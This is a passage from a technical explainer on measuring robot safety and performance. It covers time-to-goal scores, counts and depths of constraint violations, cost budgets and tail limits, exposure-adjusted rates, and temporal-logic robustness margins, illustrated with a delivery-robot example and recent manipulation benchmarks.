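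SCT penalises waiting even when the robot has good reason to wait. If the delivery robot's top speed is 1 m/s and the planner ignores the person, t* is 10 s. C then scores 1.00, B 0.91 and A 0.71, so the robot loses marks for time spent keeping clear of the person. An evaluator could instead set t* to the time of the fastest run that respects the 0.5 m rule. If that were 11 s, B would also score 1.00. But C would still score 1.00, because the formula caps the reward for speed without penalising the violation.

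Throughput measures the output of a policy in continuous use:

throughput = 3600 × successes / total running time in seconds

The five delivery runs last 71 s in total and contain three successes, which gives 152 deliveries an hour. The collision in E raises this figure because it ended the run at 6 s. If the robot had frozen for the full 30 s instead of hitting the person, the total would have been 95 s and the throughput 114 an hour. The formula needs to include the time spent dealing with each failure. If staff spent ten minutes attending to the person and restarting the robot, throughput would be 16 an hour. Arkhangelskiy similarly notes that his own scores leave out time for resets and recovery, so they don't translate directly into production rates.

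### When faster is safer

In the three successful delivery runs, the sooner the robot arrived, the closer it passed to the person. Three runs are too few to prove that speed reduced the clearance, since the person may have walked differently.

A controlled comparison gives stronger evidence. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, simulated a wheeled robot in a maze 200 times with each of several safety filters. The filter changes the robot's commands when they would bring it towards an obstacle too quickly. It can also keep an extra allowance for errors in its model of the robot's motion:

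| Safety filter | Mean time to goal | Steps that broke the approach rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 s | 55.7% |
| No extra allowance | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
| Allowance adjusted during the run | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| Full allowance | 54.4 s | 0.0% |

Removing the filter saved 12.2 s, but the robot then broke the approach rule in more than half of its steps. Breaking the rule means that the robot used up its safety margin faster in one step than the rule permits, not that it collided.

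Slowness can also be a sign of poor control. Batista and colleagues trained one version of their boat's policy in a simulator that ignored a limit on how quickly the thrusters respond. In field trials, that version swung from side to side, took 2.27 s per metre and hit 73% of its targets. The version trained with the limit took 1.89 s per metre and hit 100%. A shorter time is therefore an improvement if clearance and success hold steady, but an evaluator has to check both.

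Time to goal affects safety when the danger lasts until the system reaches its goal, as in emergency braking but not in a typical parcel delivery. In emergency braking the goal is a standstill, and the deadline depends on the time to collision, which is how long the vehicle has before contact if nothing changes speed or direction. Suppose a car must stop within 3 s. One policy stops in 2 s in nine tests out of ten and takes 4 s in the tenth, for a mean of 2.2 s. Another always takes 2.5 s. The first has the shorter mean stopping time but hits the obstacle in one test out of ten. The height of the arrival curve at the deadline is therefore more useful than the mean here. It is 0.9 for the first policy and 1.0 for the second.

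Other dangers build up gradually. A self-driving car with a failed sensor may have to leave a busy lane and stop on the hard shoulder. If the risk of being hit is constant at one in 100,000 per second, a mean of 20 s in the lane gives a risk of about one in 5,000 per incident. The mean is the right summary here, provided it includes the cars that never reach the shoulder and counts all their time exposed.

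The same standstill can belong to either group. The robot in D delays a parcel if it stops in a wide corridor, but if it stops in the doorway of a fire exit during an alarm, every second adds to the danger.

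## Counting and weighing constraint violations

None of the scores for speed penalises C for breaking the clearance rule. To make that breach count, an evaluator has to score the violation itself. Most ways of doing so start from its depth at each step. For the delivery robot, this is

dₜ = max(0, 0.5 m − clearance at step t)

which is zero whenever the robot respects the rule, so only C and E have anything to score:

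| Score | How to compute it | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 1 if dₜ > 0 at any step | 1 | 1 |
| Number of violations | Unbroken stretches with dₜ > 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Time in violation | 0.1 s × steps with dₜ > 0 | 0.8 s | 0.4 s |
| Greatest depth | Largest dₜ | 0.15 m | 0.50 m |
| Depth over time | 0.1 s × sum of all dₜ | 0.06 m·s | 0.10 m·s |
| First violation | 0.1 s × smallest t with dₜ > 0 | 5.0 s | 5.6 s |
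| Realised damage | Injury or breakage | none | the person's injuries |

The figures for depth over time assume that the gap changed at a steady rate, closing and then reopening in C and closing until contact in E. The 5.0 s for C assumes that the robot met the person halfway.

E has less time in violation than C only because contact stopped the count. An evaluator can correct this by counting the remaining 24 s as time in violation, which brings E's total to 24.4 s. In simulation, the evaluator can instead let the run continue after contact.

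Integrating depth over time ranks C and E correctly here, but only because C was brief. If the same pass had taken 1.4 s, C would have scored 0.105 m·s, worse than the collision. Greatest depth always ranks a collision as worse than a pass without contact, since only contact reaches 0.5 m. However, it is 0.5 m for both a gentle touch and a full-speed collision. For the delivery robot, a sensible minimum is to report contact, greatest depth and time in violation separately.

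### Telling one violation from two

Counting violations requires a rule for when one ends. If the minimum clearance is 0.5 m and successive readings are 0.49, 0.51 and 0.49 m, a simple count gives two violations where an observer would see one.

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for robot arms, counts repeated violations that a yes/no score would treat the same as a single one. It expresses each safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on the order of events, and compiles it into an automaton, a program with a fixed set of states that reads the run step by step. For the rule that a grasp must stay stable until release, the automaton waits, moves to a second state when a grasp begins, and moves to a "violated" state if the object slips. An ordinary automaton then stays there and can't detect another slip, so *SAFEMANIP* adds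 a recovery condition that returns it to the start, which allows repeated violations to be counted and timed. In the benchmark's kitchen simulator, rollouts that broke the collision rule at least once broke it 3.1 to 4.5 times on average, depending on the policy.

They also count a forbidden contact only if it lasts more than 20 consecutive frames (1 s), however hard it is. They chose 20 frames because it was the 90th percentile of the contact durations they measured, so roughly nine in ten contacts don't count. That tolerance is reasonable for a gripper that grazes a cupboard, but it would let a delivery robot strike a person and bounce off without recording a violation.

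A human reviewer confirmed all 81 violations that the automata flagged in recordings of human-operated robots. The reviewer checked only 19 cases that the automata had passed, so the audit is much better evidence against false alarms than against missed violations.

### Cumulative cost and budgets

Researchers in reinforcement learning often reduce violations to a cumulative cost. They start from a Markov decision process, a model of states and actions like that of Vincent and colleagues, with a reward rₜ for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost cₜ to each step and a budget d for the whole run:

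maximise the mean of r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T

subject to: the mean of c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T is at most d

The means are over rollouts. If the cost cₜ is 1 for each step in violation and 0 otherwise, the total measures time in violation. If cₜ is the depth dₜ, the total measures depth accumulated over time. The cost can also combine several rules, each with its own weight.

Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium assign costs to events such as collisions or coming close to obstacles (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, *OopsieVerse*, 2026). HASARD, a benchmark built on the video game *Doom*, does the same for hazards such as lava. Huang and colleagues list more recent robot benchmarks that also score safety by cost, including Safety-CHORES, RedVLA and VLA-Arena.

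A budget fixes the permitted amount of violation directly, in units an evaluator can interpret. This is an advantage over subtracting a penalty from the reward, where the amount of violation in the trained policy depends on how large the rewards are.

What a budget permits still depends on what the cost measures. If each step in violation adds 1, run C has a cost of 8, run E has a cost of 4 and the mean over the five delivery runs is 2.4. The policy would satisfy a budget of 2.5 even though it hit someone in one of the five runs. Adding 100 for contact raises the mean to 22.4, far over budget. However, that weight also treats one collision as being as bad as 10 s of standing too close, and whoever sets it has to justify that equivalence.

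A more general objection is that a limit on the mean permits rare, severe violations. Suppose that policy P comes slightly too close for 0.2 s in every run. Policy Q keeps its distance in 99 runs out of 100, but in the other it traps a person in a corner for 20 s:

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time in violation | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Runs with any violation | 100% | 1% |
| Mean over the worst 1% of runs | 0.2 s | 20 s |

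Under any budget on the mean, either both policies pass or both fail. Evaluators could instead require dₜ to be zero at every step, but both policies would fail. When people move unpredictably, a robot can perhaps guarantee this only by staying in its charging bay. Evaluators can relax the rule by allowing a violation in, say, 5% of runs, which rejects P but accepts Q.

A tail constraint instead limits the mean cost over the worst few runs, called the conditional value at risk. With a limit of 1 s on the worst 1% of runs, Q fails and P passes. Neither policy passes both the 5% rule and the tail limit.

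Tail constraints need a lot of data. In 100 test runs, the worst 1% is a single run, and Q has a 37% chance of completing all 100 without a violation. Any fault in the cost function also affects the tail constraint. If the cost is time in violation, C is the worst of the five delivery runs, so a limit on the worst fifth would apply only to the close pass and not to the collision.

### A policy that does nothing violates nothing

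Rollout D gets a perfect score on every measure in the first table because the robot never moved. The delivery policy violated the rule in two of five rollouts, or 40%. Adding five more runs in which the robot never moves would lower the rate to 20% without making the robot any safer around people.

What changes is exposure, meaning how often the policy gets into situations where it could break the rule:

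violations per rollout = situations per rollout × violations per situation

Suppose a situation means that the robot comes within 1.5 m of the person. Four of the original five runs (A, B, C and E) qualify, and the robot breaks the rule in half of them, so the violation rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding the five frozen runs lowers the rate to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, even though the robot still breaks the rule in half of its encounters.

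For their main score, Huang and colleagues divide the number of violations, and separately the time in violation, by the number of triggered events. A triggered event occurs when a rule's condition becomes active and the robot then either meets or breaks the obligation. For example, each new grasp triggers the rule that the grasp must stay stable.

One experiment compared three training recipes for GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot model from NVIDIA. The model completed 54.7% of tasks with the strongest recipe and 17.8% with the weakest. The strongest also had 26% fewer spells of violation, but this doesn't show progress on safety, because triggered events fell by 26% too. All three versions committed about five violations per 100 triggers.

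That flat rate hides larger changes in individual rules. Violations of the grasp rule fell from 4.4 to 2.5 per 100 triggers, while failures to get a transferred object or liquid into its container rose from 3.8 to 8.2. The pooled rate hardly moved because 88% of triggers came from two other categories, contact and the safety checks that apply when the robot starts an action. For an evaluator who cares about spills, the separate rate for the container rule is more useful.

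Instructions to be careful can also reduce exposure. When Huang and colleagues added a long list of safety rules to the prompt for a version of the same model, the share of rollouts with a violation fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but success fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. The drop in violations is a small gain for a robot that completes so few of its tasks. Another test in the paper gives quite different rates for this version, so only the comparison between prompts is informative.

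Rates per triggered event can make a clumsy policy look safer than it is. Suppose one robot grasps a glass once per task and drops it 10% of the time, while another makes ten grasps per task and drops the glass in 5% of them. The second robot has half the drop rate per grasp but five times as many drops per task. The rate also doesn't reward a policy for avoiding triggers, as when a delivery robot waits for a person to pass. The number of triggers should therefore appear beside the rate.

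In Huang and colleagues' data, the policies rank in the same order by violations per triggered event as by the share of rollouts with a violation. Accounting for exposure matters more when some policies barely act.

### Violations once the robot engages

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on 200 simulated household tasks for a robot arm, each with a safety rule that is separate from its goal. In one task, the arm must close a jar and move it to a target, and the jar has to stay on the table until it is closed. An arm that never touches the jar fails this task without breaking the rule. An automaton checks the rule at every step, and the run continues after a violation.

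Each task also has four altered versions, such as one with the objects moved and one in a different room, which makes 1,000 scenarios. Peng and colleagues ran seven policies three times on each scenario, and further experiments brought the total to more than 23,000 rollouts. Three of the policies were general robot models used as released, and the other four were models they had fine-tuned on demonstrations that completed the tasks safely.

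On the unaltered tasks, the untuned models appeared safe in 78% to 83% of rollouts, yet they completed fewer than 2% of them. In many runs, the arm never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore call a rollout engaged from the arm's first contact with such an object, and calculate a separate violation rate for engaged rollouts. By that measure, the untuned models broke the rules in 30% to 54% of the runs in which they did anything relevant:

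| Policy | Engaged | Violated, of engaged rollouts | Violated, of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, untuned | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% |
| π0.5, tuned | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| π0, untuned | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| π0, tuned | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA, untuned | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% |
| SmolVLA, tuned | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% |

The last column is the product of the other two. For π0.5 it is

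before tuning: 0.413 × 0.540 = 0.223

after tuning: 0.837 × 0.209 = 0.175

Tuning cut the violation rate among engaged rollouts by more than half, but the robot engaged twice as often, so the rate over all rollouts fell by only about five points. For π0 and SmolVLA, engagement grew enough to outweigh the improvement, so violations over all rollouts rose.

The same effect is stronger in tasks that involve putting an object into a drawer or cabinet. Untuned π0.5 engaged in 19 of 105 rollouts and broke the rule in 14 of those. After tuning, it engaged in 104 and broke the rule in 31 of those. The violation rate among engaged rollouts fell from 74% to 30%, but the number of violations more than doubled.

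Part of the overall improvement came from a change in which tasks the robot attempted. No policy broke a rule in any of the 55 tasks of picking an object out of clutter, and these tasks made up 12% of π0.5's engaged rollouts before tuning but 29% afterwards. Without them, the violation rate among engaged rollouts still fell from 61% to 29%, and it fell in each of the other five groups of tasks, so most of the improvement is real.

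The right rate depends on the decision. A developer checking whether training made the robot more careful should look at engaged rollouts. Someone deciding whether to put the robot in a kitchen also needs the rate over all rollouts, because a broken jar is equally harmful however often the robot engages. Violations per completed task measure harm relative to the work done. Untuned π0.5 had about 12 violating rollouts per completed task, and the tuned version had 0.55.

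Engagement needs a different definition for each kind of robot. First contact makes sense for an arm that has to pick things up, but a delivery robot whose only contact is a collision would have a violation rate of 100%. Leaving the starting position would be a better test for the delivery robot. Even for an arm, first contact is a weak test, since a robot that touches a cup and then freezes counts as engaged and safe. Huang and colleagues offer a stricter check that compares the share of a task's safety rules triggered by the rollout with the share triggered by human demonstrations of the same task.

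First contact is also a useful starting point for timing violations. In the cabinet tasks, untuned SmolVLA's violations typically came at 0% of the time after first contact, meaning the arm broke the rule as soon as it touched anything. Measured from the start of the run, the same violations typically came 40% of the way through, which would suggest that the robot works safely for a while. In the tasks that involve stacked objects, the tuned π0 and π0.5 typically broke the rule about a quarter of the way through the time after first contact. Developers of those two models should look at how the arm handles objects, whereas SmolVLA already fails on the approach. These times describe only the rollouts with a violation, so they should be reported with the violation rate.

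All these rates come from simulation. Peng and colleagues also compared three tuned policies on a physical arm in 12 matched conditions, with 30 rollouts per condition. Simulated and physical success rates were closely correlated (0.91), but violation rates were not (0.09). A human operator judged the physical runs, and the scenes matched only roughly, which may partly explain the low correlation for violations. Until a closer comparison exists, a simulated violation rate is weak evidence of how often a real robot will break the same rule.

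### Irreversible violations and damage

A robot can back away after coming too close, but it can't undo spilling soup on a laptop. Time in violation is a poor measure of irreversible events like the spill because it depends on when they happen. In a 30 s run, a spill at 5 s would count as 25 s of violation, while the same spill at 25 s would count as 5 s. Peng and colleagues define a separate rate for irreversible violations, but they don't classify any of their current rules as irreversible and report no figures for that rate.

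Balaji and colleagues score the damage itself. Their simulator add-on gives each object, and the robot, a health value that starts at 100 and can only fall:

health at step t = health at step t − 1 − damage at step t

Damage can come from force, heat or cold, and liquid. Each kind has a threshold below which nothing happens. For force, the formula is

damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

where the load combines impacts with squeezing or stretching, and Λ sets how quickly the object suffers beyond its threshold. Fragile objects have a low threshold and a high Λ. An object made of several parts takes the health of its worst part.

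This measure also sums the depth of violation over time, but the boundary is a force threshold and each object has its own penalty weight. Suppose a rollout loses one point per step for each newton above a plate's threshold of 20 N. It loses 30 points for a 50 N knock lasting one step, and the same for a 25 N grip lasting six steps. It loses none for a 19 N grip, however long the grip lasts.

Balaji and colleagues used the score to test GR00T on household tasks, without any extra training:

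| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 33.6 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 50.7 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29.3 |

The model opened the microwave in nearly every run and almost always damaged something. In the last row, every completed run was free of damage, so the low average must come from the failed runs. If each run counts equally, those runs averaged a health of about 12. Checking only successful runs for damage would have missed all the damage in that row.

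The cut-off for "safe" also matters. In this test, any damage made a run unsafe, but in another experiment in the same paper, a run was safe if every object's health stayed above 95. A scratch that lowered an object's health by three points would therefore make a run unsafe only in the first test. Average health is a mean over the whole run, so an early breakage lowers it more than a late one. Measuring health at the end of the run would avoid this.

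Tests on a physical robot arm give the score some support. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy only on demonstrations in which every object's health stayed at 95 or above, and another on demonstrations from operators who couldn't see the health values. They ran each policy 20 times on the arm, across two tasks. Completion rates were similar, at 75% and 70%, but the first policy behaved unsafely in 15% of runs and the second in 75%. Health values weren't available on the physical arm, so the unsafe-behavior rates are based on visible events such as spills and toppled objects.

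A person has to set approximate thresholds and weights for each object, so a health of 60 is not a measurement like 0.35 m. The model covers only objects and the robot, so scoring the collision in E would require a separate injury model with different limits for a shin and a face. Because health stays at 100 until a load crosses its threshold, a glass that the arm misses by a millimetre scores the same as one it never approaches.

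## Distance to failure as a signed margin

Scores for violations treat a narrow miss and a wide one alike. A margin, the signed distance to a stated boundary, distinguishes them.

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give an exact definition. Let S be the set of acceptable states. The signed distance of a state x is then

- the distance from x to the boundary of S, if x is in S
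- minus the distance from x to the nearest point of S, if x is outside it

For the delivery robot, the state can be the clearance alone, with S containing every clearance of at least 0.5 m. The margin of a whole rollout is the smallest signed distance at any step:

margin = minimum over t of (clearance at step t − 0.5 m)

This gives +0.60 m for A, +0.02 m for B, −0.15 m for C, +2.50 m for D and −0.50 m for E. The greatest depth of violation is zero for A, B and D, but their margins differ widely.

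Clearance stops at zero on contact, but shapes in a geometric model can overlap. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang et al., 2026) therefore sets the clearance of overlapping shapes to minus their penetration depth. This helps a planner correct a path that runs through an object, because it shows how far the shapes must move to separate. It doesn't measure how hard a real robot would hit the object, and no distance margin accounts for speed or braking.

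### Robustness of a formula

Many rules combine several conditions or apply only at certain times. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that change over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must always stay within range of a wifi router. The basic condition is μ ≥ 0, where μ is the router's range minus the robot's distance from it. Longer formulas are built from such conditions with operators such as "and", "always" and "eventually".

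A formula is either true or false of a given run, which hides how narrowly the run satisfied it. Fainekos and Pappas illustrate this with two signals and the rule that a value which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals satisfy the rule, but one does so only barely, and a little noise makes it fail. They therefore replace true and false with a number called robustness. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, set out similar rules by Donzé and Maler in a form suited to sampled recordings:

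| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| μ ≥ 0 | The value of μ at that step |
| not P | Minus the robustness of P |
| P and Q | The smaller of the two values |
| P or Q | The larger of the two values |
| always P, in a time window | The smallest value of P in the window |
| eventually P, in a time window | The largest value of P in the window |

"Always" works like an "and" over the steps of the run, so its value comes from the worst step, while "eventually" works like an "or" and takes its value from the best step. The margin of a rollout is the robustness of "always keep at least 0.5 m away", so it comes from the worst step.

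The rules also apply to nested formulas. "Eventually be within 0.2 m of the dock" expresses the any-moment rule for success, while "eventually, stay within 0.2 m of the dock for the next 2 s" adds a dwell time. The operator "until" can limit the clearance rule to the journey. Under "keep 0.5 m away until you reach the dock", a person who walks up to the parked robot doesn't cause a violation.

### What the sign and the size guarantee

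Fainekos and Pappas prove that robustness is sound, meaning that a run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates the formula if its robustness is negative. A value of zero does not determine whether the run satisfies the formula, because a state on the boundary has a signed distance of zero whether or not that state is acceptable. For the delivery robot, a margin of zero is acceptable when measured to the constraint but not when measured to contact, so an evaluator has to check such cases separately, for example with a contact sensor.

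The size of the number also has a meaning. Suppose that every value in a recording could be wrong by up to some amount. The true distance to a change of verdict is the largest such error that is certain to leave the verdict unchanged. The computed robustness never overstates this distance, for the following reasons:

1. If every recorded value shifts by less than r, the signed distance in each basic condition also changes by less than r.
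2. The minimum or maximum of several numbers can't change by more than the number that changes most, and "not" only reverses the sign.
3. The robustness of the whole formula therefore changes by less than r. If r is the size of the robustness, the result can't reach zero, so the verdict stays the same.

However, robustness can understate the distance to failure. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal is 2 from the nearest forbidden value. The computed robustness is only 1, because 0 is 1 from the nearest edge of each range and the calculation takes the larger of those two distances. If the ranges were instead "0 or more" and "0 or less", no signal could violate the requirement, but the computed robustness would be 0.

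This problem comes from "or" and "eventually". Fainekos and Pappas show that the computed value is exact for a satisfied formula that uses only "and" and "always". The clearance rule is such a formula, so B's +0.02 m is exactly how far the clearance can be off before the verdict could change. If a tracking system locates the robot and the person separately, errors of 1 cm in each position could add up to the whole margin.

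B's margin describes the recording rather than what would have happened in a slightly different run. If the person had walked 2 cm closer, a closed-loop policy might have steered further away.

The guarantee also requires each basic condition to measure a distance. Writing the clearance rule as clearance² ≥ 0.25 would give the same verdicts, but A's robustness would be 1.21 − 0.25 = 0.96, even though a 0.60 m change in clearance is enough to reach the boundary. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore describe robustness as a signed distance in the space of the functions that appear in the formula, which need not be physical space.

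### Why safety and the goal need separate margins

Signal temporal logic makes it easy to put the whole delivery task into one formula:

always keep at least 0.5 m from the person, and eventually be within 0.2 m of the dock

Suppose that A, B and C each stop 0.05 m from the dock, which gives a goal margin of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 m. D stays 10 m away, so its goal margin is 0.2 − 10 = −9.8 m. If E had covered 6 m when it hit the person, its goal margin is 0.2 − 4 = −3.8 m. The "and" takes the smaller margin in each row:

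| Rollout | Clearance margin | Goal margin | Robustness of the whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.60 m | +0.15 m | +0.15 m |
| B | +0.02 m | +0.15 m | +0.02 m |
| C | −0.15 m | +0.15 m | −0.15 m |
| D | +2.50 m | −9.80 m | −9.80 m |
| E | −0.50 m | −3.80 m | −3.80 m |

Every sign is correct, since only A and B satisfy the formula, but the sizes are misleading. A's score comes from how accurately it docked, and any clearance above 0.65 m would give the same score. If A had stopped 0.19 m from the dock, its score would have fallen to +0.01 m, below B's, even though A passed the person with far more room than B did.

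Among the failed runs, the motionless robot in D scores worst, well below the robot in E, which hit someone. The collision doesn't affect E's score. A robot that stopped in the same place without touching anyone would also score −3.8 m. A developer who chose policies by this score could prefer one that collides near the dock to one that stays put.

This happens because the formula compares two distances with different consequences. Being 3.8 m short of the dock means a late parcel, while being 0.5 m inside the clearance limit means a collision. Safety and the goal therefore need separate margins, as in the two middle columns of the table. The combined formula is still useful for deciding pass or fail.

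### Mixed units

The comparison is even less meaningful when the conditions use different units. Kress-Gazit and colleagues, whose pancake test appeared earlier, found a clear example in another task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had six policies push a bowl across a table with a robot arm and wanted the arm to keep off the table while pushing. They used this rule:

always, if the contact reading is above 100, the height of the hand is above 0.25

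The contact reading was around 20 when the arm touched nothing and above 500 when it touched something. "If P then Q" means "not P or Q", so the robustness at each step is the larger of two numbers:

max(100 − contact reading, height − 0.25)

With no contact, the first number is about 100 − 20 = 80, far larger than any height margin, so it sets the score. With contact, it is below −400, and the height margin sets the score instead. The scores formed two clusters, one near 80 for runs where the arm never touched the bowl and one near 0 for runs where it did. Kress-Gazit and colleagues attribute the clusters to the different ranges of the two signals.

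Averaging such scores would be a serious mistake, because the mean can rank a policy that usually violates the constraint above one that never does. Suppose a policy pushes the bowl in nine runs, each time with the hand 0.05 too low, and never reaches the bowl in the tenth, which scores 80. Its mean robustness is (9 × −0.05 + 80)/10, or about 8.0. A policy that keeps the hand 0.05 above the limit in all ten runs has a mean of only 0.05.

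One remedy is to put the signals on a common scale first, as Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) do in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* by normalising every signal to the range from −1 to 1. The numbers are then comparable in size, but the choice of range acts as a weight. Rescaling also doesn't fix the delivery example. Dividing clearance margins by 3 m and goal margins by 10 m gives −0.98 for D, the motionless robot, and −0.38 for E, the collision, so D still scores worse.

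For the bowl, treating contact as a yes/no condition that decides when the height rule applies is simpler. *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) assigns yes/no facts a value of plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false. Under that convention, a run with contact gets a height as its score, while a run without contact scores plus infinity, so an evaluator can count it separately as a run in which the rule never applied.

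### When one moment decides the score

B came within 0.52 m of the person for a moment. Another robot might follow someone at 0.52 m for ten seconds and get the same margin of +0.02 m, because a minimum depends on a single step.

Mehdipour and colleagues call this problem locality. They use "masking" for the related problem that one part of a formula can hide the rest, as A's docking distance hid its clearance. They are mainly concerned with programs that search for a path with high robustness. A minimum gives such a program no information about how to improve the other parts of the path, and the resulting paths are sensitive to noise.

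Averaging uses more of the recording but can hide a violation. Lindemann and Dimarogonas replace the minimum in "always" with an ordinary mean. In C, the 0.8 s in violation adds up to −0.06 m·s. If the robot's margin averaged +0.5 m over the other 9.2 s, the mean for the whole run would be

(9.2 × 0.5 − 0.06)/10 = +0.45 m

even though the run broke the rule. Lindemann and Dimarogonas acknowledge that a positive average doesn't imply satisfaction, and they add further constraints to their controller to compensate.

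Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this error by checking for violations first. For an "always" rule, with η as the normalised margin at each moment, they compute:

- if η ≤ 0 at any moment: the mean of η over the run, counting positive values as zero
- otherwise: the geometric mean of 1 + η, minus 1

Good moments can then no longer offset a violation, but they can still mask a near miss. If η is 0.9 for nine tenths of a run and 0.001 for the rest, the minimum is 0.001, but the averaged score is (1.9⁹ × 1.001)^(1/10) − 1 = 0.78. Mehdipour and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that a single moment near violation would lower the score substantially, but in this example an ordinary mean would give 0.81, only slightly higher.

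For violations, the averaged score is depth integrated over time, then divided by the length of the run, so it also depends on when the recording stops. Without normalisation, C's score would be −0.06/10 = −0.006 m. If the recording had continued until 30 s with no further violation, the score would be −0.002 m.

The minimum is the right measure for contact because one moment of contact can injure someone. An evaluator can distinguish B from the robot that follows a person by reporting both the minimum and the time spent with a margin below, say, 0.1 m.

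### Margins in time

Robustness based on distance does not measure how late a robot arrives within the time limit. Under the formula "be within 0.2 m of the dock at some moment in the first 30 s", a robot that arrives at 10 s and one that arrives at 29.9 s score the same if they stop equally close to the dock.

Time robustness instead measures how far events could shift in time without changing the verdict. Silvetti and colleagues credit Donzé and Maler with the earliest version, from 2010. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021) explain it for a sampled recording in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*. For a basic condition, right time robustness counts how many further steps the condition keeps its present truth value. The count is positive if the condition is true and negative if false. Left time robustness counts backwards in the same way.

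In their example, one condition is true at steps 3, 4 and 5 and false at step 6, so its right time robustness at step 3 is 2. Another condition is true at steps 3 and 4 and false at step 5, so its value at step 3 is 1. The usual rules give 1 for "both conditions hold" and 2 for "at least one holds". As with distance, a positive result means the requirement is met and a negative result means it is violated, but zero doesn't determine which.

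Silvetti and colleagues define a version for logs that contain events with timestamps. If an event must happen within b seconds of a start time, its margin is the slack before the deadline:

slack = start time + b − arrival time

With the 30 s limit, the slack is 16 s for A, 19 s for B and 20 s for C. A robot that arrived at 32 s would have a slack of −2 s. D and E have a slack of minus infinity because their logs contain no arrival.

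For a single deadline, slack is the time limit minus the time to goal, so it adds no information to the time to goal. Slack is more useful when an event can also happen too early. Silvetti and colleagues mention a rule that a patient's blood pressure must be measured between 10 and 20 minutes after an injection. The margin is the distance to the nearer end of the window, so a reading at 15 minutes has a margin of 5 minutes and one at 11 minutes has a margin of 1 minute.

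They also prove that clock errors can change robustness by at most the sum of the errors in all the timestamps. If a log records the departure 3 s early and the arrival 3 s late, A's slack is wrong by at most 6 s, which isn't enough to change A's verdict.

Time robustness doesn't replace a clearance margin. C has the most slack of the five runs and broke the clearance rule.

### What happens between samples

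A robot that travels at 2 m/s and records its position ten times a second moves 0.2 m between samples. Mehdipour and colleagues show a path on which every sampled position is clear of an obstacle but the line between two of them passes through it.

If sampling misses the moment when the robot was closest to an obstacle, the computed clearance margin is too large. For an "eventually" requirement, such as reaching the dock, the computed margin can be too small, because the robot may have been closest to the dock between two samples.

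Fainekos and Pappas derive a limit on the error. They assume a known bound E on how far the signal can move within one sampling interval. Under suitable conditions on the sampling and the time windows, they show that

sampled robustness − E ≤ true robustness ≤ sampled robustness + E

If the person stands still and the robot moves at up to 2 m/s, E is 0.2 m. A's sampled margin is +0.60 m, so its true margin must be at least +0.40 m. B's sampled margin is only +0.02 m, so its true margin could be as low as −0.18 m, and the recording doesn't prove that the robot respected the rule.

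For a simple minimum, half this allowance (0.1 m) is enough, because every moment is within half an interval of a sample. Confirming a margin of 0.02 m would require more than 50 samples a second. If the person also walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the closing speed rises to 3.5 m/s and the required rate to almost 90 samples a second.

Sampling can also leave a time window empty. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a recording has samples every half second up to 2.0 s and ends at 2.4 s. The formula applies from 2.2 s to 4.2 s, so no sample falls inside its window. The formula counts as true, and its robustness is plus infinity, because that is the minimum of an empty set by convention.

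A collision can cause the same error. E's recording ends at 6 s, so a clearance rule that applied only from 10 s onwards would give E a perfect score. An evaluator should therefore check that each recording covers every window in the formula before calculating robustness.

Sampling more often reduces the error between samples, as does the method of Zhou and colleagues, which covers the whole interval. Fainekos and Pappas also suggest adjusting the sampling rate during a run according to the current robustness, so a delivery robot's logger could record more often when the robot is near someone.

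### Measuring a margin on a real robot

On a real robot, each quantity in the formula needs its own measurement. In the bowl test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculated the hand's height from the arm's joint angles and used a sensor on the hand to detect contact. They suggest using classifiers, programs that assign observations to categories, for conditions that the robot's sensors can't measure directly.

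Calculating the delivery robot's margin requires the gap between its body and the person's, which is harder to measure than the distance between their centres. If a tracking system models the person as a circle of radius 0.25 m, an arm that reaches 0.6 m from the centre makes the true gap up to 0.35 m smaller than the calculated one. A pass recorded at 0.70 m could therefore have a true gap of only 0.35 m, the same clearance as in C.

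The measurements should come from a system independent of the policy, such as cameras on the ceiling. If the robot fails to detect a person and drives into them, a log based on its own detections may contain no small clearances. The margin would then be least reliable in the runs where a perception failure caused the danger.

A clock offset between the robot's log and the cameras' log also causes position errors. If the offset is 0.05 s, a robot moving at 2 m/s is 0.1 m from its position in the combined record.

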